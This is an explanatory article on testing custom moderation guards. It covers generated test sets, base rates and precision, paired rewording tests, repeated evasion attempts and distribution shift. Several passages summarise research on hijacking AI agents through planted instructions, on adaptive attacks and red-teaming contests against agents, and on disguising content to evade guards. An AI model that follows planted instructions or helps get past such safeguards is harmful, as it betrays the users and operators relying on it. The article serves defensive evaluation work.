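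Some products now supply the examples as well. Optimizely's *Create and train an input guardrail* describes a tool that splits the author's rule into at most five narrower policies, writes example messages labelled "Blocked" or "Allowed", and trains a classifier on them. The author can correct the examples and add others, then try the guard on sample messages. Lakera's *Custom Guardrails* describes an AI assistant that builds the guard from a description and runs the first tests. The author can add more tests and, if a result looks wrong, describe a change that is applied to the guard immediately.

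A model can write a hundred test messages in less time than most people need for five, and it can help people who don't know where to start. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with "writer's block".

Rule writers can also ask a model to cover a rule systematically. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had a model list the ways in which cases under a rule can differ, then write borderline examples for each. One rule required a customer service bot to give a set reply when a customer repeats or rephrases the same message three times. The model wrote a conversation in which the customer asks whether adding selections to a bet raises the payout, then whether it lowers the payout, and then what happens if they remove some. Two AI judges disagreed about whether this was repetition.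 The case shows that the rule needs clarifying, and few rule writers would think of it.

The main danger is that the model misreads the rule in the same way when it writes the tests and when it enforces the rule, so the tests don't reveal the mistake. Mazza and Levi provide indirect evidence that model-assigned labels are unreliable. They trained guards on generated examples and measured their accuracy on a test set that people had put together. Accuracy was 58% with unchecked examples, 53% (barely above chance) when one model criticised and revised its own examples, and 85% when two judges had to agree on each label after a debate. All of these roles used GPT-5-mini, so a model can evidently catch many of its own mistakes if the procedure forces it to consider objections. However, the debate would probably not expose a misreading that every copy of the model shares.

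A model also can't write tests for rules it has no information about. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model research and write sections of an advertising policy, starting from a one-sentence description of each. For exploitative adverts, the model's section worked as well as the one experts had written, with an F1 of 0.92 against 0.91. For financial claims, it scored only 0.60, against 0.88 for the experts' section, because the experts' rules relied on the company's own compliance language and disclaimers. The model would probably have left the same requirements out of any tests it wrote.

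Generated messages may also be easier to judge than real ones. Mazza and Levi tested ten models on two test sets for each of four rules, one compiled by people and one generated by a model. People had checked the labels in the generated sets, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the differences in results.

| Accuracy on human-curated / generated tests | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
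|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveal employees' GPS locations | 87% / 98% | 82% / 97% | 77% / 93% |
| Detect health advice | 73% / 94% | 85% / 97% | 75% / 81% |
| Redirect customers who repeat themselves | 94% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 89% / 86% |
| Check that a plan follows its instructions | 92% / 93% | 80% / 58% | 87% / 88% |

All ten models did better on the generated tests than on the human-curated ones for the privacy and health rules, even though the generator was meant to write borderline cases. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 6% of the generated health examples and 27% of the human-curated ones. Results for the other two rules were mixed, and GPT-4.1 did much worse on the generated plans. An author therefore can't tell in advance whether a generated test will make a model look better or worse than it is. Each set had between 112 and 200 examples, and the researchers work for a company that builds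 guards.

*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found a similar drop in moderation models' performance from synthetic tests to real posts. LlamaGuard did very well on generated examples of hatred towards immigrants but labelled an openly hostile real post as safe. The paper suggests that generated text follows predictable grammatical patterns and lacks the disguised slurs and coded threats that people use.

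A model may also favour itself when it both writes and marks a test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages, translate one another's texts into English and rank the translations. Each model ranked its own translations higher than the other two did, by an average of 0.26 to 0.55 places out of three. When the models wrote the texts but an independent program scored the translations, the advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 places. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models tend to do better on tests they generated.

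This bias was strongest in languages the models handled poorly, such as Bemba and Aymara, where each model reused its own narrow set of phrases. It almost disappeared for Gemini and Claude in a separate task with English prompts, but not for GPT-4.1. Ranking translations is also quite different from checking yes-or-no verdicts. The bias is probably a smaller risk for a forum in English than for one in a language with little text online.

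Having another model check the answers only partly solves the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that models grading one another can become consistent while drifting from human judgement, so their agreement is not enough to validate a test.

Authors can keep much of the speed by using the generated messages without their labels and deciding what should happen to each one before looking at the model's answer. Any mismatch is either a labelling mistake or a place where the policy is unclear, and both are worth finding before the guard goes live. Because the classifier in a tool like Optimizely's has already learned the answers to its training messages, the author also needs to test it on different ones.

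## Base rates: why a good score can still mean mostly false alarms

A test set with independent cases and sound labels can still give the wrong impression of a guard, because it usually has a much higher proportion of violations than real traffic does. Violations make up half of the forum guard's test set but only 1% of the forum's comments. That 1% is the base rate, or prevalence. Even if the guard has the same recall and false-positive rate in both places, its precision will be much lower on the forum.

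### Working out precision on the forum

Call the base rate p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. If N comments arrive, pN of them are violations, and the guard correctly flags rpN. The other (1 − p)N comments are acceptable, and the guard wrongly flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to the forum guard, with its true recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 5%.

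| Base rate | Correct flags per 50,000 comments | False flags per 50,000 comments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test set's mix) | 22,500 | 1,250 | 95% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 2,250 | 67% |
| 1% (the forum) | 450 | 2,475 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 2,498 | 1.8% |

When violations are already rare, making them rarer hardly changes the number of false alarms, but the number of correct flags shrinks. At a base rate of 1%, 11 of every 13 flags are wrong. The guard is still informative, since a flagged comment is about 15 times as likely to be a violation as a random one. But if the forum deletes every flagged comment, it will lose more than five acceptable comments for each violation.

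Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The forum guard is right about 92.5% of the time on a half-and-half test and 95% of the time on the forum, so its accuracy rises even though its precision falls sharply. A guard that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the forum.

In practice, the author has only the test results to put into the formula. A recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% give a precision of 7.5% on the forum. But if the 10% comes from one false alarm in ten comments, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Even if the recall were exactly 80%, the precision could be anywhere from 2% to 29%.

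When a vendor or a paper publishes only a precision, a reader can still convert it to another base rate. The ratio of correct flags to false ones is (r ÷ f) × (p ÷ (1 − p)), where r is the share of violations flagged, f is the share of harmless comments flagged, and p is the share of all comments that are violations. A filter with 80% precision on a half-and-half test makes four correct flags for each false one, so r ÷ f is 4. If only 2% of real comments are violations, the ratio becomes 4 × 2/98, and precision drops to 7.5%.

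Half-and-half tests are common in research on personal filters. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) had 16 people build filters for YouTube comments and chose the comments so that nearly half would match the filter's description. An earlier filter experiment also used a pool that was nearly half toxic. Balancing the test set makes sense because 100 comments at a realistic base rate might include only one or two violations, too few to measure recall. But the precision measured on a balanced set doesn't apply to real traffic until it is adjusted for the real base rate.

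### How low the false-positive rate has to be

The formula also works backwards. If the author wants a precision of q, the guard's false-positive rate can be at most:

f = rp(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

The next table assumes 90% recall. Its last column shows how many random acceptable comments the guard would have to check without a false flag to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-flag rate is no higher than the one in that row. The calculation uses the same bound as for any run of tests without a mistake.

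| Base rate | Share of flags that should be right | Highest false-positive rate allowed | Acceptable comments needed, with no false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | 0.91% | about 330 |
| 1% | Nine in ten | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 0.09% | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | Nine in ten | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Ten acceptable comments are far too few to test whether a guard meets the 0.91% limit on false alarms. The forum guard would let all ten through 60% of the time, compared with 91% for a guard that just met the limit. On 330 acceptable comments, the forum guard would be expected to raise about 16 false alarms, so its author would quickly see that it exceeds the limit.

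Proving that a guard is good enough takes more work than proving that it isn't. A guard with a false-positive rate of 0.45%, half the limit, would have only a 23% chance of passing 330 acceptable comments without a false flag. Its author would usually see one or two false flags, and would need a larger sample to show that the guard meets the target.

Raising recall improves precision only slightly. If the forum guard caught every violation, its precision at a 1% base rate would rise only from 15% to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 27%. Adding categories to a policy to catch a few more violations can therefore make the flags less trustworthy.

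### Rare attacks on AI agents

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect on programs that detect hijacked AI agents. An agent that handles email or payments, for example, is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a message it reads. The detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. In eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

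One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one attack with one harmless case, it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

The detector also needs a cut-off score for raising alerts, and the researchers chose one that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test data, the detector then caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one. If only 0.1% were attacks, precision would be 0.4%. A second detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, reached 24% precision at the 2% rate but caught only 68% of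 attacks.

A third detector did almost perfectly and flagged no harmless sessions. But it had learned to recognise wording left by the program that generated the test data. It flagged nothing in a different collection of agent records, so it missed every attack there.

### Ordinary comments and near misses

The false-positive rate is an average over all acceptable content, some of which is much harder to classify than the rest. Abbasi and colleagues' first detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of near misses. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only near misses. The 7.6% figure came from a test in which 27% of the harmless sessions were near misses.

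The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, which is closer to a custom guard because it is a written prompt. It has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it caught 87% to 88% of attacks in both collections of agent records. But it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless records in one collection and 31.3% in the other, which included the near misses. If 2% of records were attacks, its precision would be 32% at the lower false-alarm rate and 5% at the higher one. The collections differed in other ways, so near misses may not explain the whole gap.

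Content filters' false-alarm rates also differ between test sets. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which protect a chatbot against attempts to get round its safeguards, wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one exam set and 26% in a harder one. Larger versions generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

Testing on near misses can reverse the ranking of two guards. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scored each guard by the percentage of harmful prompts it blocked minus the percentage of harmless prompts it blocked. With ordinary harmless prompts, one guard scored 87 points and the other 80. With harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, the first guard scored 22 and the second 71. An author whose test set included only ordinary harmless prompts would have chosen the guard that was much worse at distinguishing near misses from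 violations.

Suppose that 10% of the acceptable comments on the forum are near misses, and that the forum guard flags 32% of those but only 2% of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%, or the same 5% as before. The same guard could be used on a knitting forum where near misses make up 2% of acceptable comments, or on a boxing forum where they make up 30% because members often talk about hitting people. Even if 1% of comments on both forums were violations, the guard's precision would be 26% on the knitting forum and 8% on the boxing forum.

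The choice of acceptable test comments matters just as much. This guard would have an 82% chance of raising no false alarms on ten ordinary comments, but it would raise about three on ten near misses. Neither result is the forum's false-positive rate, so the author should score near misses separately from random acceptable comments.

### How common are violations?

A few research teams have measured base rates by having people label posts from large platforms. The largest study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), used tweets posted during one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, following Twitter's policy at the time. In random samples of 30,000 tweets in each of eight languages, an average of 0.29% were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French.

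*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier studied the same day's tweets with a broader definition of hate that included attacks on political groups. It found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, compared with 0.25% in the later study. Political hate made up as much as 66% of the German total, so much of the fourfold difference comes from whether the policy covers political groups.

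Reddit's figures are higher because the definition is broader still. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) searched 97 popular communities for comments that broke any of eight widely shared norms. The norms cover personal attacks and bigotry, but also abusing moderators and telling someone they are too sensitive. Classifiers picked out possible violations, and paid workers checked a sample. An estimated 6.25% of comments broke a norm in 2016 and 4.28% did in 2020–21, though the later figure could plausibly be from 2.5% to 6.3%.

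The last column below shows the precision the forum guard would have at each base rate if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

| What counted as a violation | Base rate | Forum guard's precision |
|---|---|---|
| Violent hate speech on Twitter, 2022 | 0.025% | 0.4% |
| Hate speech under Twitter's policy, 2022 | 0.29% | 5% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, including political targets, 2022 | 0.7% | 11% |
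| Breaches of Bluesky's policy in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample | 2.7% | 33% |
| Breaches of eight norms on Reddit, 2020–21 | 4.28% | 45% |

In practice the guard's rates would change. Narrowing a policy makes violations rarer and also turns some former violations into near misses. If a forum narrows its ban from all insults to attacks on protected groups, every ordinary insult becomes allowed content that looks like a violation. In *HateDay*, tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

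The 2026 Twitter study found the same problem with current language models. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a written definition of hate speech and told it to classify merely offensive posts as acceptable. It achieved high recall only with very low precision. The prompt may have been part of the problem, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the people labelling the tweets looked for direct attacks and incitement. Offensive tweets were the main source of false alarms for the other classifiers they tested.

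Rare violations and near misses together explain why test scores can differ so much from results on real posts. *HateDay* reports average precision, which combines a classifier's precision at different levels of recall. It was 87.2% on HateCheck's short functional tests, 40% on academic collections of hate speech and 9.4% on the random tweets. Some of this drop occurs because hateful tweets are so rare in the random sample that a classifier ranking them by chance would score about 0.7%. The classifiers did much better than chance, but were far too unreliable to remove tweets on their own.

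What a study counts also affects its base rate. Facebook has said that about 0.1% of views on its platform were of hate speech, but a guard judges each post once, however many people see it. Similarly, the rate per dialogue can be much higher than the rate per message. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of dialogues with companion chatbots. If 1% of messages were harmful, independently of one another, 27% of dialogues with 31 messages would contain at least one. The study also relied on a classifier to score the dialogues. Users had shared these dialogues, and people may be more likely to share shocking ones.

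People also often mistake the share of content that a model flags for the base rate. On the forum, the guard flags 5.9% of comments, nearly six times the true share of violations. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of people using a chatbot, an auditing model flagged 43.2% of responses in the first week and 43.9% in the second. Those figures include any false alarms, and the study defined risk broadly. Neither chatbot study provides a usable base rate for a narrow rule, such as a ban on dosing advice.

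Even careful labelling can inflate a small base rate. If 0.3% of comments are violations and a labeller marks one acceptable comment in 200 as a violation, the measured rate will be about 0.8%. Tonneau and colleagues reduced this risk in the 2026 study by rechecking every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful.

Safeguard authors rarely know their base rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. For example, a defence against impersonation in video and voice calls that stops 90% of attacks and allows 99% of legitimate calls has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of calls are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are. The paper also warns against calculating precision from legitimate calls chosen to be difficult, which would make the defence look worse than it is on normal traffic.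 If the forum owner estimates that 0.5% to 3% of comments are violations, they should expect a precision of 8% to 36%.

Ho and colleagues also suggest checking only the riskiest moments, such as requests for large payments, because attacks are more common among them. On a forum, the guard could check only comments that members have reported. If 10% of those were violations, its precision would be 67%. Reported comments probably include more near misses, though, and if that doubled the false-positive rate, precision would fall to 50%. The guard would also miss every violation that nobody reported.

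### When mostly false alarms are acceptable

A guard whose flags are usually wrong can still be worth having if a flag only sends the content to a person. In Abbasi and colleagues' study, an alert sends a session to an analyst. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacks, the detector with 7.6% precision would raise 203 alerts and catch about 15 of the attacks. The analyst would read about a fifth of the sessions instead of all of them.

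Tonneau and colleagues make the same case for hate speech. No cut-off gave their classifiers both high precision and high recall, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. They therefore simulated a system in which people review the highest-scoring tweets first. They assumed that three reviewers read each tweet, and that each reviewer earns $20 an hour and reads 100 tweets an hour. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets would then cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

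A forum owner may have no revenue, but can use the same wage and reading speed to calculate that it costs 20 cents for one person to review a comment. The table compares four ways of running the forum for a day. It assumes that wrongly removing a comment costs $1 in lost goodwill and that reviewers make no mistakes. The cost of leaving a violation up depends on the forum, so the comparison has three versions, each using a different cost.

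| Daily cost, by cost of each violation left up | $5 | $50 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | $2,500 | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Guard removes everything it flags | $2,725 | $4,975 | $27,475 |
| One person reviews everything it flags | $835 | $3,085 | $25,585 |
| One person reads every comment | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

At $5, automatic removal is slightly worse than having no guard. The guard wrongly removes 5.5 comments for each violation it catches, so automatic removal is better than no guard only if a violation does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. At a base rate of 0.1%, a violation would have to do about 55 times as much harm. Reviewing the flags is the cheapest option at both $5 and $50, even though 85% of the flags are false alarms.

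The $500 column weakens the argument that a very costly miss excuses low precision. A $500 miss does justify tolerating false alarms, but it also makes the 50 violations the guard misses each day the main expense. Once each miss costs more than about $190, having someone read everything is cheaper than relying on the guard. A forum with such serious violations needs much better recall.

Review also requires enough people. Volunteers reading 100 comments an hour would need 29 hours to get through the forum guard's 2,925 daily flags. If they read only 500 a day, in no particular order, they would find about 77 violations, and the system would catch 15% of violations rather than 90%. They could use their time better by starting with the comments that get the most attention. In the Twitter study, two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and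 11% of hateful tweets accounted for 80% of the engagement.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they upheld one false flag in 20, the forum would still lose about 124 acceptable comments a day. Tonneau and colleagues assumed three reviewers for each tweet because even their trained annotators agreed only moderately. Using three reviewers for each flagged comment would triple the forum's review cost to $1,755 a day.

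Chatbots leave less room for review, because the user is waiting for an answer. If a clinician's guard wrongly blocks a question about whether a medicine needs to stay in the fridge, correcting the mistake the next morning is little help. The guard's author can still choose a milder response than blocking, such as asking the user to rephrase the question. Ho and colleagues similarly note that more false alarms may be justified when an alarm leads to a call back to confirm a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

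## Reworded and deliberately disguised content

All the calculations for the forum guard assume that it catches 90% of violations however people phrase them. In practice, its recall depends on the wording, which varies for two reasons.

Ordinary variation comes from people making typing mistakes, using slang or dialect, writing in another language, or putting an insult in the last line of a long comment about something else. Deliberate variation comes from someone who words a violation to get it past the guard. A single comment may not show which kind it is, since a misspelled insult can be hasty or intentional. After the author improves the guard, someone trying to get past it will change their wording, but hurried members will keep making the same mistakes at about the same rate. The author can therefore sample the hurried members' comments to measure how well the guard works on them.

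### Paired tests

A paired test shows how the guard responds to a small change. In a same-answer pair, the wording changes but the correct verdict stays the same. In an opposite-answer pair, changing one detail reverses the correct verdict. Here is one of each for a forum that bans personal insults.

| Kind of pair | First comment | Second comment | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | "You're a fool, Sam." | "Sam, what a fool you are." | Flag both |
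| Opposite answer | "Everyone here thinks you're a fool." | "Nobody here thinks you're a fool." | Flag only the first |

The idea comes from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted it to language models in CheckList, a method described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList's "invariance tests" are same-answer pairs. For example, the researchers swapped place names in tweets about airlines, which shouldn't affect whether a tweet sounds positive or negative. Google's commercial tool failed 20.8% of these tests. CheckList's "directional expectation tests" make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults.

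*HateCheck* applies the same approach to hate speech. Its 3,728 short test cases cover 18 kinds of hateful expression and 11 kinds of acceptable text that contrast with them, such as negated hateful statements. To decide what to test, the researchers interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, most of whom had no technical background. In December 2020, Google's Perspective classifier got 98.6% of the most explicit hateful cases right but only 3.8% of the negated ones, apparently because it had learned to react to hateful words even when they were negated. Tonneau and colleagues found related errors on real tweets, where classifiers misjudged tweets that quoted hate rather than expressing it.

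A forum whose members write in several languages can't simply translate its English pairs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs that also have an innocent meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

Same-answer pairs are easy to write, because the author can reword any real comment and compare the two verdicts without deciding which is right. But a guard that flagged every comment would pass every same-answer pair. An author therefore also needs opposite-answer pairs, and should count one as passed only if both verdicts are right. The guard that flags everything would then fail all of these pairs, even though half of its verdicts on them would be correct.

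### How consistently guards judge rewordings

Published measurements of consistency vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, report some of the worst results. They tested six open guard models from Meta, IBM and Google on chatbot answers that a small language model had reworded. An answer counted as inconsistent if at least one rewording changed the guard's verdict. Less than 1% of the answers that a guard had confidently judged safe were inconsistent, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently judged unsafe.

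If custom guards behaved the same way, rewording would often let violations through but rarely cause false alarms. The higher figures probably exaggerate the problem, though. A guard that changed its verdict on only 5% of rewordings would change it at least once in 40% of sets of ten. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. One published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", and a guard could reasonably score those differently. The same small model wrote the rewordings and checked them. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, about a third of the pairs it accepted weren't close enough in meaning, though it was more reliable when the researchers kept only its most confident answers.

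Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to be more consistent. One training method reduced the changes in verdict mainly by pushing all the scores towards "safe", which made the guards less accurate. A method designed to avoid this made the guards more consistent and most of them more accurate.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had people relabel the rewritten answers in case their meaning had changed. The new labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The researchers tested four safety judges, which are models that do the same job as a guard, on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers in three new styles. In the worst case, a judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers, up from 6 in the original style. Another style made all four judges slightly more accurate. Llama Guard 3 didn't miss more harmful answers in any of the new styles, but it raised more false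 alarms in two of them. An author therefore can't assume that a change of style will always affect a guard in the same way.

More recent models are often steadier. In *Style Over Substance* (September 2026), Zhou, Ye and colleagues added text that changed the tone of a chatbot's reply but left the reply itself intact. They also measured how often each judge gave conflicting verdicts when shown the same reply several times. Changes in tone reversed about 2% of the correct verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other language models. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is the most relevant to custom guards because that model received its grading rules as a written policy. None of the additions changed more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, and it gave conflicting verdicts on 1.5% of unchanged replies.

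Additions that also made a new claim had more effect, and one of them reversed 20% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies. Zhou and colleagues reduced that to under 2% by instructing the same model to grade only the harmful content and ignore tone and framing. Someone who finds a weakness like this may be able to fix it by changing the policy.

Translating a request can change a guard's verdict more often than rewording it in English. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given what the user asked for. They reworded each request six ways in English and translated it into five languages. To measure noise, they also made trivial changes to the spacing, after which one model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts. English rewordings changed the verdicts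 of general-purpose models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the spacing changes did. Among nine smaller guards, translation added an average of 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic, while the strongest general-purpose models barely changed.

Some failures were far worse than these averages suggest. When the researchers translated a request for a highly rated Paris hotel into Turkish, one guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%. But the test may understate how much rewording matters, because the researchers changed only the user's request, not the action the guard was judging. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts even when they removed the request.

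Rewording the guard's instructions can also change its verdicts. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared several descriptions of a judge's role that meant the same thing, and one consistently led the judge to label more answers harmful. Even tidying a policy's wording is therefore a reason to rerun the regression set.

### Why a fixed test set can't measure resistance to a determined sender

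All of these experiments used rewordings that the researchers prepared in advance. When the forum blocks a comment, a determined sender can keep trying new versions until one gets through. The author finished the test set before any of this happened, so it may include none of the wordings that a sender finds by trial and error.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that a perfect score on undisguised violations can reveal little about how a guard handles disguised ones. They took five of the strongest guards in their tests and kept only violations that all five had caught, so each guard started with 100% recall. They then disguised the violations, using automated methods that adjusted the disguise in response to a model's verdicts. The guards' average miss rates on the disguised versions ranged from 20% to 93%. An author who had compared the five on the original violations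 would have had no reason to prefer one over another.

Even a sender who learns nothing from each refusal can benefit from trying again. The forum guard misses 10% of violations. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

The chance of getting at least one comment past the guard is 41% with five attempts and 88% with twenty. The guard's recall would still be 90%, because recall is the share of violating comments caught, not the share of people stopped. The forum's records would even show more caught violations than before, since every failed attempt adds one.

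However, real attempts are unlikely to be independent. The guard may recognise some violations in almost any wording but often miss others. Suppose that half of the senders have a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have an 18% chance. The average is still 10%, but only 52% of the senders would get through within ten attempts. Variation between senders always lowers the share who get through if the average stays the same and nobody learns from their failures.

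The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how repeating attacks affects their success against AI agents, though not against guards. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), CAISI staff tried to hijack an agent into carrying out five harmful tasks. Single attempts succeeded 57% of the time on average. When staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some attacks evidently almost never worked, however often staff repeated them.

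But a determined sender can change the attack between attempts. CAISI also worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks specifically for this agent's model. They developed the attacks on some of the agent's ordinary tasks and tested them on others. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. A sender who learns from each refusal could therefore do better than the 65% in the forum example, though a sender would do much worse if the guard recognised the message in any wording.

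With enough effort, somebody will probably get past any current model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. But each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so even one that failed only once in 5,000 attempts would have a 98% chance of failing at least once. The number of successes differed sharply between models, which is a more useful result for anyone choosing one.

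### Where determined senders matter less

Many custom guards have few users who would try ten times to get past them. On a patients' forum, members who post dosing advice are mostly trying to help, and many will drop the subject when the guard blocks them. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) covers 11.8 million content removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. At least three-quarters of the users had no recorded removals after their first. But some of them had stopped posting, and others may have learned to avoid detection rather than follow the rules.

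Suppose the running example's 500 daily violations come from 500 different members, and the guard blocks 450 and misses 50. If 20 of the blocked members each make up to nine more attempts, about 12 of them will get through. That is a modest addition to the 50 missed the first time, so this forum's owner would do better to work on ordinary variation. Repeated attempts are a bigger concern for a chatbot that can grant refunds, or for a forum where a group is harassing one person, because those senders have a strong reason to keep trying and a single success may do the damage.

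Operators can also limit retries. If the forum stopped people after three attempts, a sender's chance of success would fall from 65% to 27%, assuming independent attempts. Facebook already imposes a similar limit. In 2022, it suspended people for a day if it deleted one of their comments and they had already broken the rules recently. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used 412 million Facebook comments to compare people whose comments scored just above and just below the threshold for automatic deletion. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking, and this effect outlasted a temporary drop in commenting. However, the study counted only violations that Facebook later hid or deleted, so people who had learned to get past its checks would appear to have stopped breaking the rules.

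Limits work best where people can't easily get a new account, such as in a class chat or a company's internal assistant, but do little on a site where anyone can open another one in a minute. Suspending everyone the forum guard flags would mostly penalise members who had broken no rule, because about 85% of the comments it flags are acceptable. A person should therefore confirm the violation before suspending anyone.

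A guard may also be only one of several checks. If a second check caught 90% of the violations that the guard missed, independently each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would fall from 65% to about 10%. Two language models are unlikely to be that independent. CAISI found that attacks which worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones. Reports from members are a more independent check, and they suit a public forum, where other people see whatever gets through. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that such reports can lead Facebook to remove comments that its classifier scored too low to delete.

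In a private conversation with a chatbot, nobody else is there to report a harmful answer. If the chatbot can grant refunds, the business can still require staff to approve each one. But if the answer itself is harmful, as with dangerous medical advice, the damage may be done as soon as the user reads it. Anyone building a guard against such answers needs testers who will keep trying to get past it, and should record how many times they tried and how many attempts succeeded.

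## When the content, the rule or the model changes

A guard's results can get worse even where nobody is trying to get past it. One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the content on which an author tested a guard and the content the guard meets in use. An old test result can also become misleading because the owner revises the policy or the vendor replaces the underlying model, even if members go on writing exactly the same comments. (A change in the base rate alters precision too, even if the guard's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.)

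All three changes could happen to the forum guard, which starts with a recall of 90%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a precision of 15%.

Suppose a rival forum closes and its members arrive with their own slang. A fifth of the violations now use that slang, and the guard catches only 40% of those, though it still catches 90% of the rest. Its recall falls to 80%, so it misses 100 violations a day instead of 50.

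Or suppose the owner allows insults aimed at public figures, which accounted for 200 of the 500 daily violations. If the guard still flags 90% of these insults, 180 previously correct flags a day become false alarms, and its precision falls from 15% to 9%.

Finally, suppose the vendor switches to a model that flags more readily. Recall rises to 93%, but the false-positive rate doubles to 10%. The moderators receive about 5,400 flags a day instead of 2,900, and again only 9% are correct.

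Each change affects the author's twenty test comments differently.

| What changes | Old test comments | Author's old labels | Guard's old verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | No longer typical | Still right | Still valid |
| Policy | Still typical | Some now wrong | Out of date |
| Underlying model | Still typical | Still right | Out of date |

Rerunning the old test after the slang arrives would produce the same score as before, because none of the twenty comments contains the slang. After a change of model, rerunning the test is exactly what the author should do. After a policy edit, the author has to correct the labels first. (Labels can also go out of date without an edit, through criteria drift.)

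### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test a classifier on unseen examples from the same datasets that supplied its training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin gathered 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included direct requests for harmful material, attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, and instructions hidden in emails or other documents that an AI agent might read. The harmless ones included everyday questions and work emails from the energy company Enron.

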